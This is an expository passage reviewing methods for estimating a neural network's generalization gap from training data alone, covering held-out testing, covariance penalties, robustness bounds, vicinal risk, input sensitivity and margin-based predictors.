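# Predicting a neural network's generalization gap from perturbed training data, without test data

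## The generalization gap and how it is normally measured

A neural network's generalization gap is the difference between its accuracy on its training examples and its accuracy on new ones, which is usually lower. Researchers normally measure the gap by keeping some labelled examples out of training and counting the network's mistakes on them afterwards. Since about 2018, they have also tried to estimate it using only the trained network and its training data. Many perturb the training examples by cropping or rotating an image, blending it with another, or pushing it towards the point where the network's answer changes, and then record how the network responds. They hope that a network that stays accurate under such changes will also be accurate on new images.

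### Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap

An image-classifying network computes its prediction in stages, called layers, using adjustable numbers called weights. The first layer turns an image's pixel values into a new list of numbers, and each later layer transforms the list from the layer before it. The list an image produces at a given layer is its representation at that layer. The last layer gives a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score, so a small change there can flip the prediction. Several methods for estimating the generalization gap use an example's distance from this boundary, called the margin.

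Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the training set until the predictions match the labels. Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers, the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) and the number of examples used for each adjustment (the batch size).

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on unseen examples from the same source. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network with 99% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy has a gap of 19 percentage points. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, define the gap as the error rate on unseen examples minus the error rate on training examples, which gives the same number.

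The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) competition supplied several groups of trained networks, and the first group, Task 1, shows why the gap needs to be measured. It holds 96 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks cover every combination of six choices, such as two or six convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) and a batch size of 8, 32 or 512. Mouton (2024) reports in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that every network reached at least 99% training accuracy, while test accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 86.3%. The gaps therefore lie between roughly 13 and 33 points. Training accuracy is nearly useless for ranking these networks by gap, since it varies by at most one point while test accuracy varies by almost twenty.

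The organisers did this deliberately, because if some networks had stopped at 80% training accuracy and others at 100%, a method could have scored well just by measuring how far each had been trained.

### Networks that fit random labels

A network can reach near-perfect training accuracy without learning any real relationship between images and their labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and training standard networks without changing any hyperparameters. An Inception network, a convolutional design with about 1.65 million weights in this version, reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing among ten classes gives. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but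 its test accuracy was 85.75%. The generalization gap was therefore about 90 points with random labels and 14 points with true labels, even though training accuracy was identical.

The result held beyond this one pair. On ImageNet, with about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error climbed steadily with the fraction. The usual remedies against overfitting did not explain the 76-point difference in test accuracy between true and random labels. Random cropping of the training images together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised test accuracy on the true labels by only about three points, from 85.75% to 89.05%.

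This was hard to reconcile with the textbook account, in which the gap stays small because the family of functions that a model can express is too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity, a standard complexity measure, is based on how well the functions in such a family can match random labels. It is near its maximum for these networks, so the bound it gives on the gap is too loose to rule anything out. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the observation that the learning algorithm generalizes well despite having no simple model class.

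A useful predictor of the generalization gap has to use the trained weights, the training data, or both. A number that depends only on the architecture, the weight count or the hyperparameters is the same for Zhang and colleagues' two Inception networks, even though their gaps are 14 and 90 points.

### Held-out data and its price

The usual solution is to test the network on new examples. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the procedure. Researchers split the labelled data at random, typically using two thirds for training and one third for testing, or 90/10 if the dataset is large. They train the network on the first part with fixed hyperparameters, then compare its predictions on the second part with the true labels. They use the test set only once, because choosing between models on the same test set biases the final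 figure.

First, a test set uses up labeled examples that could have been used for training, and Jiang and Baek (2022) point out in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that good labels are usually expensive. Holding out 1,000 images matters little in a dataset of 50,000 but a great deal in a small one. Oxford Flowers, another of the PGDL datasets, has 102 classes and 2,040 training images, or 20 per class, so holding out 1,000 would leave about ten per class to train on. The measured accuracy is also a little lower than a network trained on all the data would reach, since training on fewer examples normally produces a worse model. Raschka notes that one can retrain on all the data after testing, but that no test data then remains to measure the retrained network.

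The second cost is sampling error. A held-out set is a random sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different accuracy. For a network with accuracy *a* on *n* independent held-out examples, the standard error is the square root of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. Take 1,000 examples and an accuracy of 85%:

- 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275
- 0.1275 / 1,000 = 0.0001275
- the square root of that is 0.0113, or about 1.1 percentage points

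A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true accuracy plausibly lies between 82.8% and 87.2%. The gap has the same uncertainty, because training accuracy is computed over the whole training set and adds none. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so halving the standard error takes 4,000 examples.

A precision of 1.1 points is enough to tell the best network in Task 1 from the worst, but not to rank neighbours reliably, since 96 networks spread over 19.5 points are on average a fifth of a point apart. Testing two networks on the same examples helps somewhat, because they tend to get many of the same images right. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 126 classification papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. Among papers that used a test set, the median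 size was 500 images and the median lead in accuracy was one point. They calculated that confirming a one-point lead would take a test set at least eight times as large, even after accounting for the overlap between models. In 86% of the papers, the probability that the claimed winner was not really better exceeded 5%.

The formula is sound for a single finished network and independent test examples. But people rarely want to set aside a separate test set, as Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, so they turn to resampling. The most common form, cross-validation, divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains ten models on nine parts each, tests each model on the part it didn't see, and averages the results. Every example is used for both training and testing, but never for the same model. This takes ten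 training runs, and the error bar is less reliable because the training sets overlap. Experiments in *Cross-validation failure* (2017) found that the simple formula understates the real error. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) compared two kinds of model on five datasets and found that the best test-set size changed with the model, the data and the amount of noise.

### Estimating the gap without new examples

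The alternative is to predict the gap from only the trained network and its training set. In the PGDL competition, entrants submitted code that took a fully trained network and its labelled training images and returned one number. This number is a predictor of the gap, and papers often call it a complexity measure. Formally, for any two networks trained on the same data, the one with the larger number should have the larger gap. Only the order matters, so outputs of 3 and 7 are as good as 0.1 and 0.9.

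A ranking is easier to get right than a numerical gap. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. A method that underestimates each by ten points still ranks them correctly, even though it puts the best model at 65%. Estimating the gap in percentage points requires some networks whose gaps are already known. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) summarized each network by statistics of its margins, fitted a linear formula to a pool of networks with measured gaps, and applied the formula to networks outside the pool. Predicting a new network's gap this way takes no test data, but measuring the gaps in the pool required held-out examples.

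Rankings are enough for model selection, where one trains many networks with different hyperparameters and keeps the best, and for architecture search, where a program tries many network designs and would otherwise need a validation set to choose between them. Someone needs a numerical estimate when they are about to use a network, have no labelled examples to spare and want to know roughly how often it will be wrong. Predicting the gap without test data is most useful for small datasets, where examples are hard to spare for testing and a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of the error.

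Many researchers care at least as much about understanding why some networks generalize. A quantity that follows the gap across many kinds of network might point to the reason, but the two might equally be related only because some hyperparameter affects both. Jiang, Foret and colleagues also mention that a differentiable predictor, meaning one whose slope with respect to the weights can be computed, could be added to the training objective to push networks towards smaller gaps.

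Three related lines of work have similar aims but use different inputs. The first perturbs the weights instead of the data. Sharpness measures record how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, and pruning measures record how much performance a network loses when some of its weights are deleted.

Another method uses new examples without labels. Jiang and Baek trained the same network twice from different random seeds and counted how often the copies disagreed on unlabelled test images. The disagreement rate could in principle be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate, but it came close to the pair's average test error, so the method is attractive when fresh unlabelled images are plentiful.

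Under distribution shift, the new examples come from a different source than the training data, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) estimates accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, with an average error of about four points when given 1,000 images. The generalization gap, as defined above, covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

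### Refitting the model or evaluating it

There are two ways to experiment with perturbed training data. In the first, one changes the data, retrains from scratch and compares the new model with the old. Zhang and colleagues' use of random labels is an extreme case of this. In the second, one keeps the trained network fixed and records its accuracy or scores on altered copies of its training examples.

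Evaluating a network on altered images takes one pass through the data for each alteration, whereas refitting repeats the whole training run, which could mean 1,200 passes through the training set for a Task 1 network. PGDL's rules made refitting nearly impossible. Entries had to process a network in about five minutes on average, and the organisers hid the optimization method, so an entrant could not have repeated the original training faithfully.

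The two experiments also give information about different quantities. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues distinguish the error of one fitted model from the average error of all the models that a training procedure would produce on datasets of the same size. Refitting is naturally informative about the procedure, while evaluation concerns a single trained network. PGDL called for the second, because two networks with the same hyperparameters can have different gaps due to random starting weights or example order, and the organisers wanted a good predictor to rank those networks correctly too.

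Accuracy on altered training images is not guaranteed to match accuracy on new images, because the altered images still closely resemble ones the network has already fitted. Refitting the network on perturbed data has firmer theory behind it, especially the covariance penalties that statisticians developed for much simpler models.

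## What perturbed data can say about prediction error: theory before deep networks (1998–2012)

In statistics, a model's optimism is the amount by which its training error understates its error on new data. *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) attributes optimism to using the same data to fit the model and to check it. When error means the share of wrong predictions, optimism is essentially an older name for the generalization gap. However, the classical theory measures optimism only on new labels for the training inputs. This restriction matters a great deal for image classifiers.

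### Optimism and the covariance formula

The basic result concerns regression, where each label is a number. Suppose label *y*ᵢ equals some true value at input *x*ᵢ plus random noise with variance σ². A model fitted to *n* such examples produces a fitted value *ŷ*ᵢ for each of them. Now imagine drawing one fresh label at each of the same *n* inputs. The average squared distance between the fresh labels and the fitted values is the in-sample prediction error, and on average over the noise

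expected in-sample prediction error = expected training error + (2/*n*) × Σ cov(*ŷ*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

The covariance term is large if a fitted value tends to be high when its own label happens to be high, as in a model that fits noise.

The proof starts by expanding both squared errors. The terms in *y*² and *ŷ*² have the same expectation in each, so only the cross term −2*yŷ* differs. A fresh label is independent of the fitted value, so the expectation of their product is the product of their means. The training label helped determine the fitted value, so the expectation of their product also includes their covariance. The expected error on fresh labels therefore exceeds the expected training error by twice the covariance per example. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and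 Tibshirani, 2024) states the result for any fitting procedure.

For linear regression with *p* parameters the covariances add up to *p*σ², so the correction is 2*p*σ²/*n*. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) has a small simulated example with 20 points, a noise variance of 2 and a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five coefficients:

- the correction is 2 × 5 × 2 / 20 = 1.0
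- the training error was 1.99, so the corrected estimate is 2.99
- the true in-sample error of that fitted curve was 2.40

Leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the curve 20 times, leaving out a different point each time, gave 3.59, and a single point accounted for 40% of that. The covariance correction is exact on average over many draws of the noise, but it can be off for one set of 20 points, and here it was off by 0.59.

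### Ye's procedure: perturb the labels and refit

Most models have no parameter count that can safely take the place of *p*. In 1998 the statistician Jianming Ye proposed measuring the equivalent quantity by experiment, and he called it the generalized degrees of freedom. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, set out the procedure:

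1. Add a small random number to every label. Hauenstein and colleagues mostly used noise with a quarter of the labels' standard deviation.
2. Refit the model from scratch to the perturbed labels and record the new fitted values.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
4. For each example, regress its fitted value on its perturbed label across the repeats, and keep the slope.
5. Add up the *n* slopes.

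A slope of 1 means that the fitted value changes by as much as its label, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't change with its label. If a model predicts the average of all the labels, raising one label by 1 raises its fitted value by 1/*n*, so the slopes sum to 1, which is the number of parameters in the model. For linear regression with *p* parameters, they sum to *p*. The estimate of prediction error is the training error plus 2σ²/*n* times this sum. The step from slopes to covariances relies on a 1981 lemma by Charles Stein, which requires normally distributed noise and a fit that changes smoothly with the labels.

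Hauenstein and colleagues tried the procedure on five kinds of model, including a neural network with seven hidden units. With numerical labels, the estimate for the linear model exactly equaled its parameter count. The estimate for random forests was near zero, apparently because refitting a forest on identical data changes its predictions more than the perturbation does. Yes/no labels were harder to handle because adding a small number to a 0 or a 1 makes no sense. Some labels must be flipped instead, and the network's estimate varied by a factor of two with the number flipped at once. Stable estimates also needed about 100 repetitions of the whole calculation, or 25,000 model fits for a dataset of 250 points. They concluded that cross-validation was more reliable and required less computation.

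### Covariance penalties against cross-validation

Patil and colleagues trace the general covariance formula to Efron's papers of 1986 and 2004. The 2004 version also covers classification, replacing squared error with either the count of mistakes or the deviance (a loss based on the probability that the model gave to the true label). The covariance then uses a transformed fitted value, which for deviance is the log-odds. Because the covariances can't be observed directly, one estimates them by treating the fitted model as the truth, drawing new labels from it, refitting, and measuring how each label moves with its own prediction. The 2004 paper also showed that cross-validation behaves like a randomized version of a covariance penalty, so the penalty should vary less, provided that the assumed model is believable.

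*Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* compares covariance penalties with cross-validation on 100 simulated sets of outcomes for 200 transplant patients. The true total error averaged about 214. The root-mean-square error in estimating it was 34.8 for covariance penalties and 48.8 for cross-validation. The setup favours the penalties, because the simulation drew new labels from a model of the same form as the one that generated the data.

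In the same simulations, both estimates were negatively correlated with the true error, so they tended to be lower in runs where the fitted model was worse. They estimated the average error of the fitting procedure reasonably well but gave no useful information about which individual fits had turned out badly, which is what entrants to PGDL were later asked to predict.

The penalties also assume fixed inputs. Error at new inputs is usually higher. For linear regression with normally distributed data, an explicit adjustment due to Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani replaces the factor 2 in 2*p*σ²/*n* with 2 + (*p* + 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1). With 20 points, this factor is 2.43 for five parameters and 21 for 18 parameters. The adjustment is minor for small models but dominates once the number of parameters approaches the number of examples.

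### Label perturbation applied to neural networks

Repeated refitting takes a lot of computation. At 250 refits per estimate, a PGDL Task 1 network could need 300,000 passes through its training set. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, reduced this to one additional training run. They added tiny noise (a scale of 0.00001) to the label matrix and retrained with the same starting weights and order of examples, so any difference in the outputs came only from the labels.

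On fully connected networks with up to four hidden layers, they found roughly one degree of freedom per 100 parameters, and fewer in deeper networks with the same parameter count. They then scored each network by its training deviance plus twice its degrees of freedom. The rank correlation between this score and five-fold cross-validation error was 0.985 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.994 on CIFAR-10. Using the raw parameter count instead gave −0.95 and −0.78. Because the score includes the training deviance and the target was total error, these correlations don't isolate how well the penalty alone ranks the gaps. The networks were also small and used sigmoid activations, which the smoothness argument behind the method relies on.

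Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, applied Ye's method to networks with a single hidden layer and yes/no labels. They flipped a few labels at a time, refitting after each change, until they had flipped every label. Estimates agreed closely whether they flipped one or twenty labels in 200. This is more reassuring than the 2017 result, although the earlier study varied the number over a much wider range. The most computationally intensive configuration took two million fits.

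In one of Zhou and Landsittel's settings, the labels were unrelated to the eight inputs, and the network had ten hidden units and 101 weights. Its generalized degrees of freedom came to 178 for 200 examples. Changing a label therefore moved its fitted value by 0.89 of the change on average, so the network was close to memorizing the labels. Ten times as much weight decay reduced the degrees of freedom to 116. Together with Gao and Jojic's ratio, this suggests that a parameter count can overstate or understate a network's complexity. A measure derived from cross-validation gave 404, with a standard error of 57, compared with about 1 for the label-flipping estimate. Zhou and Landsittel argue from such comparisons that label perturbation is the more stable measure of complexity, but they did not test whether it predicts held-out accuracy.

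Even with unlimited computation, the classical correction would fail on the networks considered here. Patil and colleagues point out that when a model fits every training label exactly, its fitted values are the labels themselves, so its degrees of freedom are always *n* and its optimism is always 2σ². A smooth interpolating model and a jagged one therefore get the same correction. The networks in PGDL's Task 1 would also get nearly the same correction, although their generalization gaps differ widely.

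Photographs have almost no label noise, because a second person labelling the same picture of a cat will nearly always say "cat". The in-sample optimism is therefore also close to zero. The 14-point gap of Zhang and colleagues' Inception network on true labels comes almost entirely from testing on new images, which the fixed-input theory does not cover.

Patil and colleagues extend degrees of freedom to new inputs. They match a model to the linear regression that would have the same optimism on fresh data, and the resulting degrees of freedom can fall as an interpolating model grows. But computing them first requires an estimate of the prediction error, so they help interpret a known gap and cannot replace held-out data.

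### The algorithmic robustness bound

Another line of theory keeps the trained model fixed and looks at points near the training examples. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, contrast it with stability, an older idea that concerns how much the model changes when one removes a training example and refits. A learning algorithm is (*K*, ε)-robust if one can divide the space of input-label pairs into *K* cells, chosen without looking at the training data, such that the loss at any point in a training example's cell is within ε of the loss at that example. If so, then with probability at least 1 − δ

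|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + *M* × √((2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

The left side is the gap, measured in loss. On the right, ε bounds how much the loss varies within a cell, and *M* is the largest possible loss, which is 1 if the loss counts mistakes. The square root accounts for sampling error, since the share of training examples in a cell differs somewhat from the true probability of landing there. It grows with the number of cells because there are more shares to estimate. The proof adds the error from variation within cells to the sampling error.

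Margins are the simplest case. If every training example lies at least a distance γ from the decision boundary, we can choose cells less than γ across, and every point in a training example's cell is classified the same way as that example. So ε is zero, and a larger γ permits fewer cells. Xu and Mannor also allow exceptions: if 5% of the training examples are too close to the boundary, the bound for a loss that counts mistakes rises by five percentage points.

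For feed-forward networks they show that ε is at most α^*d* β^*d* γ, where *d* is the number of layers, β limits the steepness of the activation function, α limits the summed absolute weights entering any unit, and γ is the cell size. The bound doesn't depend on the width of the layers, but it can grow exponentially with depth. With α = 2, β = 1 and ten layers, a difference between two inputs could grow by a factor of 1,024.

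The number of cells is a bigger problem. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, *M* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is 5.4 percentage points with 100 cells, 16.7 points with 1,000 and 52.7 points with 10,000. At about 36,000 cells it reaches 100 points, and the bound no longer limits the gap. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and splitting the range of just 16 of them in half makes 65,536 cells. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) noted early on that such bounds are generally loose because the number of cells is unspecified and may be very large.

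Xu and Mannor also prove that a learning algorithm generalizes, in the limit of unlimited data, if and only if it is "weakly robust", meaning that its average loss on nearly every possible test set is close to its training loss. This condition nearly restates generalization and gives no quantity that can be computed from training examples.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduced the dependence on *K* by tightening the sampling term. The sum runs only over cells that contain training examples, and *K* enters through a logarithm. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that this left the role of ε unchanged.

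Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, then derived a version of the bound that can be calculated from the training set, and applied it to 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. For one large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, it guaranteed an error of at most 0.3, much lower than a bound of 100%. However, the computable correction depends only on the partition, the number of training examples in each cell and a few constants, not on how the network behaves inside the cells. For a given partition it is the same for every network, so two networks with equal training loss get equal guarantees. Than and Phan recommend this version for certifying a model and a different, uncomputable one for understanding generalization.

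The theory gives a reason to evaluate a trained network on altered training images, since the results provide a lower bound on ε. They may underestimate ε because its definition takes the worst loss anywhere in a cell, while ten random crops of an image show only the worst loss among ten points.

### Vicinal risk: altered examples in place of new ones

A more direct justification for using altered examples comes from Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, a paper from 2000. Training error is the average loss over a distribution that puts all its weight on the exact training points, which is a crude picture of where new examples will fall. They replaced each point with a small cloud around it, its vicinity, and kept the label:

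vicinal risk = (1/*n*) × Σ (average loss over inputs *x* drawn near *x*ᵢ, with label *y*ᵢ)

The cloud around a training example can be a normal distribution centred on the example or, for an image, a set of shifted and rotated copies. For linear regression with normal clouds, minimizing the vicinal risk is the same as ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights. The experiments were small and tested the approach as a way to train classifiers. On a breast cancer dataset with ten training examples, a linear classifier trained this way, with cloud sizes adapted to the local density of the data, had an error rate of 9.6%, compared with 11.1% for a support vector machine, then a leading method.

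One can compute the same average for a trained network. The vicinal risk minus the training error then estimates the gap without refitting or a partition, and its accuracy depends on how closely the clouds resemble the real distribution of images. With clouds of zero width, the vicinal risk equals the training error, so the estimated gap is zero. Very wide clouds include unrealistic images and images that should have a different label. Mixup, which some PGDL entrants used as a probe, is another choice of cloud, stretched along the lines between training examples.

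Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive a related trade-off for networks trained on augmented data. Their bound on the generalization gap has one term for the difference between the original and the augmented data, one for how much the trained weights depend on individual examples, and one for sensitivity to the choice of augmentation. All three depend on the largest displacement the augmentation can cause. Larger displacements reduce memorization more but make the data less realistic.

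Training with augmentation also brings back Efron's original difficulty. A network trained on random crops has been fitted to cropped copies of its training images, so its accuracy on new crops of those images is partly training accuracy and overestimates its accuracy on unseen images.

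## Sensitivity and margins of trained networks (2018–2020)

The algorithmic robustness bound and vicinal risk both depend on how a trained network behaves near its training examples. In 2018, researchers began measuring this behavior on hundreds or thousands of networks at a time and comparing the results with the networks' generalization gaps. Some measured sensitivity, or how much a network's outputs change when its input changes slightly. Others measured margins, the sizes of the smallest input changes that flip the network's answer.

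### The norm of the input-output Jacobian

A CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, so at any image it has 30,720 slopes, one for each pair of an input and an output. The table of these slopes is the input-output Jacobian. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, reduced it to one number, its Frobenius norm:

‖*J*(*x*)‖ = √(Σ (∂*p*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ)²), summed over all classes *i* and pixel values *j*

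Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class *i*. The network's last step, the softmax, turns the raw class scores into these probabilities. If one adds normal noise with a tiny variance ε to every pixel value, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about ε‖*J*‖².

Novak and colleagues studied only fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. They varied the width, depth, activation function, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and kept only networks that fitted essentially the whole training set, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10. On all the datasets they compared, networks with larger Jacobian norms tended to have larger gaps. They showed this in scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is hard to compare with later results.

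They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Networks trained on true labels had smaller norms and smaller gaps than networks trained on random labels. Training with augmentation also gave smaller norms and gaps than training without it, as did training on small batches rather than on the whole training set. The random-label pairs are a demanding test because both networks have the same architecture and hyperparameters. A rival measure, which counted how often units switched on or off as an image was shifted sideways, did not track the gap across networks of different sizes, since larger networks have more units to switch.

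Novak and colleagues averaged the norm over test images. This requires no labels, but a predictor of the gap is not supposed to use new images. Training images are a doubtful substitute because the norm is unusually small near them. Along a path through three MNIST training images, the norm dropped sharply near each one.

The softmax also distorts the norm. Novak and colleagues derived that the norm of the true class's slopes is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is that class's probability. This product is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.001 at *p* = 0.999. A network that has fitted its training set gives nearly every training image a *p* close to 1, so the norm on those images would largely reflect the network's confidence. The product is also close to zero when the network is confidently wrong, and some misclassified test images had norms many orders of magnitude below those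 of correctly classified ones.

### Output variance under input noise

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity before the softmax. They added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input, recorded the change in each of the *K* raw class scores *f*ₖ, averaged the changes over the classes, and took the variance over images and noise:

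*S* = Var((1/*K*) × Σ [*f*ₖ(*x* + noise) − *f*ₖ(*x*)])

They connected *S* to the loss on new data in three steps:

1. They approximated the usual training loss, cross-entropy, by the square root of half the squared error in the probabilities. This works best for networks that put nearly all the probability on one class.
2. Squared error has three parts: bias (the error of the average prediction over many training runs), variance (the spread of predictions between runs) and label noise. They took label noise to be zero and approximated the bias by the training loss, which is also close to zero. Only the variance remains.
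3. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Without added constants, such a network's output is a local slope times its input. If the weights were independent random numbers, the variance of the slope would determine both the spread of outputs between networks and the response to noise. The first equals the slope's variance times the mean squared input value, and the second equals it times the noise variance.

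Together these give

test loss ≈ √(((*K* − 1)/(2*K*)) × *S* × mean squared input value / noise variance)

Trained weights are not independent random numbers, and Forouzesh and colleagues describe the approximation as crude. It still fitted well when they trained standard convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet) on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until the training loss was almost zero. The correlation between the logarithms of *S* and the test loss was 0.97. In five narrower comparisons, such as fully connected networks of different depths, the correlations were 0.91 to 0.97.

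These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Many of the networks started from random weights without the usual scaling, and their test losses differed by many orders of magnitude, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among VGG and ResNet networks with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation fell to 0.65, still higher than the 0.12 for the Jacobian norm that Novak and colleagues had used. Computing *S* also took less than a tenth as long as computing the Jacobian norm.

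Novak and colleagues found that slopes of the softmax probabilities predicted test performance better than slopes of the raw scores, while Forouzesh and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups studied different architectures, and Forouzesh and colleagues tried to predict the test loss, which, like *S*, depends on the scale of the scores. Accuracy doesn't depend on this scale. Dividing all of a network's scores by 10 divides *S* by 100 but leaves every prediction the same.

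The sensitivity measure *S* can rise with test loss while the share of wrong predictions falls, which is a serious problem for predicting a gap in accuracy. For four-layer networks trained on MNIST, *S* had a correlation of 0.96 with test loss but −0.76 with the share of wrong predictions, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. After Forouzesh and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the probabilities better matched the networks' actual accuracy, the correlation with the share of wrong predictions was 0.09.

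*S* does better than the Jacobian norm on the choice of inputs. The main experiments used test images, but for networks trained on 6,000 MNIST images, the values of *S* on training and test images had a correlation of 0.9999, so one can compute *S* from training data alone.

For networks with unscaled random starting weights and no regularization, *S* before training was strongly related to test loss after training, so it can help compare architectures without training them. But *S* before training is the same whether the labels are true or random, so it can't reflect the much larger gaps that random labels cause.

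### The margin and its first-order formula

Sensitivity counts every change in the output, whether or not it affects the prediction, while the margin depends only on the smallest change that flips it. Finding this change exactly is intractable for a deep network, because the decision boundary is a complicated curved surface. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximated each class score by a straight line around the example, which gives a simple formula:

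margin ≈ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)) / ‖∇*f*ᵢ(*x*) − ∇*f*ⱼ(*x*)‖

Here *f*ᵢ is the score of the true class, *f*ⱼ is the score of a rival class, and ∇*f* is the gradient, the list of a score's slopes with respect to the inputs. The numerator is the true class's lead over the rival. The denominator is how much that lead shrinks per unit of distance when the example moves in the direction that reduces it fastest.

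Take a network with two inputs that gives a picture of a cat a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Suppose the gradients are (2, 1) for cat and (−1, −3) for dog:

- the lead is 3 − 1 = 2
- the difference between the gradients is (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5
- the margin is 2 / 5 = 0.4

The most damaging change is 0.4 units in the direction opposite to (3, 4), or (−0.24, −0.32). The cat score becomes 3 − 0.48 − 0.32 = 2.2 and the dog score becomes 1 + 0.24 + 0.96 = 2.2, so the two classes tie.

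In a real network the gradients change between the input and the boundary, so the true distance may be longer or shorter than this estimate. The highest-scoring rival is also not always the nearest. If "bird" scored 0 but its gradient differed from cat's by a vector of length 15, its boundary would be only 3 / 15 = 0.2 away.

The margin's denominator consists of differences between rows of the raw-score Jacobian, so a margin is a lead in score divided by a kind of sensitivity. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the margin unchanged because the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold. This removes the problem that *S* has with accuracy.

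Elsayed and colleagues applied the same formula inside the network by replacing the input *x* with the example's representation at a hidden layer. This gives the distance the representation would have to move to change the network's answer. They used margins as a training objective rather than to predict generalization. On MNIST with 80% of the training labels randomly altered, a network trained to have large margins at every layer reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

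Random noise and the smallest input change that flips a prediction can give very different estimates of a network's sensitivity. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space have much effect on the last hidden layer. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so about 0.5% of its variance falls on the sensitive ones, whereas the margin formula finds the most sensitive direction for a given pair of classes.

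The paper also measures how far a training image can be moved in a chosen direction before the network's answer changes. In an MNIST network, the average distance rose with test accuracy over ten passes through the training set, with a correlation of 0.99. But many quantities rise while a network learns, so this is only weak evidence that the distance could rank finished networks.

### Margin distributions as a predictor

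A single smallest margin is a fragile summary because one odd training image can determine it. Jiang and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on margins, used the whole distribution, in five steps:

1. Compute the representation of every training image at four layers: the input and three hidden layers spaced evenly through the network.
2. At each layer, calculate the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, and drop the misclassified images.
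3. Divide the margins by the square root of the layer's total variation, which is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the representation across the training set.
4. Reduce the margins at each layer to five numbers: the median, the lower and upper quartiles, and two "fences" that mark the ends of the distribution without its outliers.
5. Take logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers and fit a linear regression that predicts the gap from them, using a pool of networks with known gaps.

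The third step is needed because margins at hidden layers depend on an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes no predictions, but it makes the margins measured between the two layers ten times larger. The square root of the total variation grows by the same factor, so the ratio of the margins to it stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues judged the predictions by *R*², which is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the gaps from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than always predicting the average gap. *R*² has no lower limit, as Mouton notes. At an *R*² of 0.90, the typical error is √0.10, or about a third, of the standard deviation of the gaps.

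They fitted the regression to 90% of the networks and predicted the gaps of the other 10%. The table gives *R*² on the networks left out, averaged over ten such splits. ResNet-32 is a 32-layer convolutional network with connections that skip layers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

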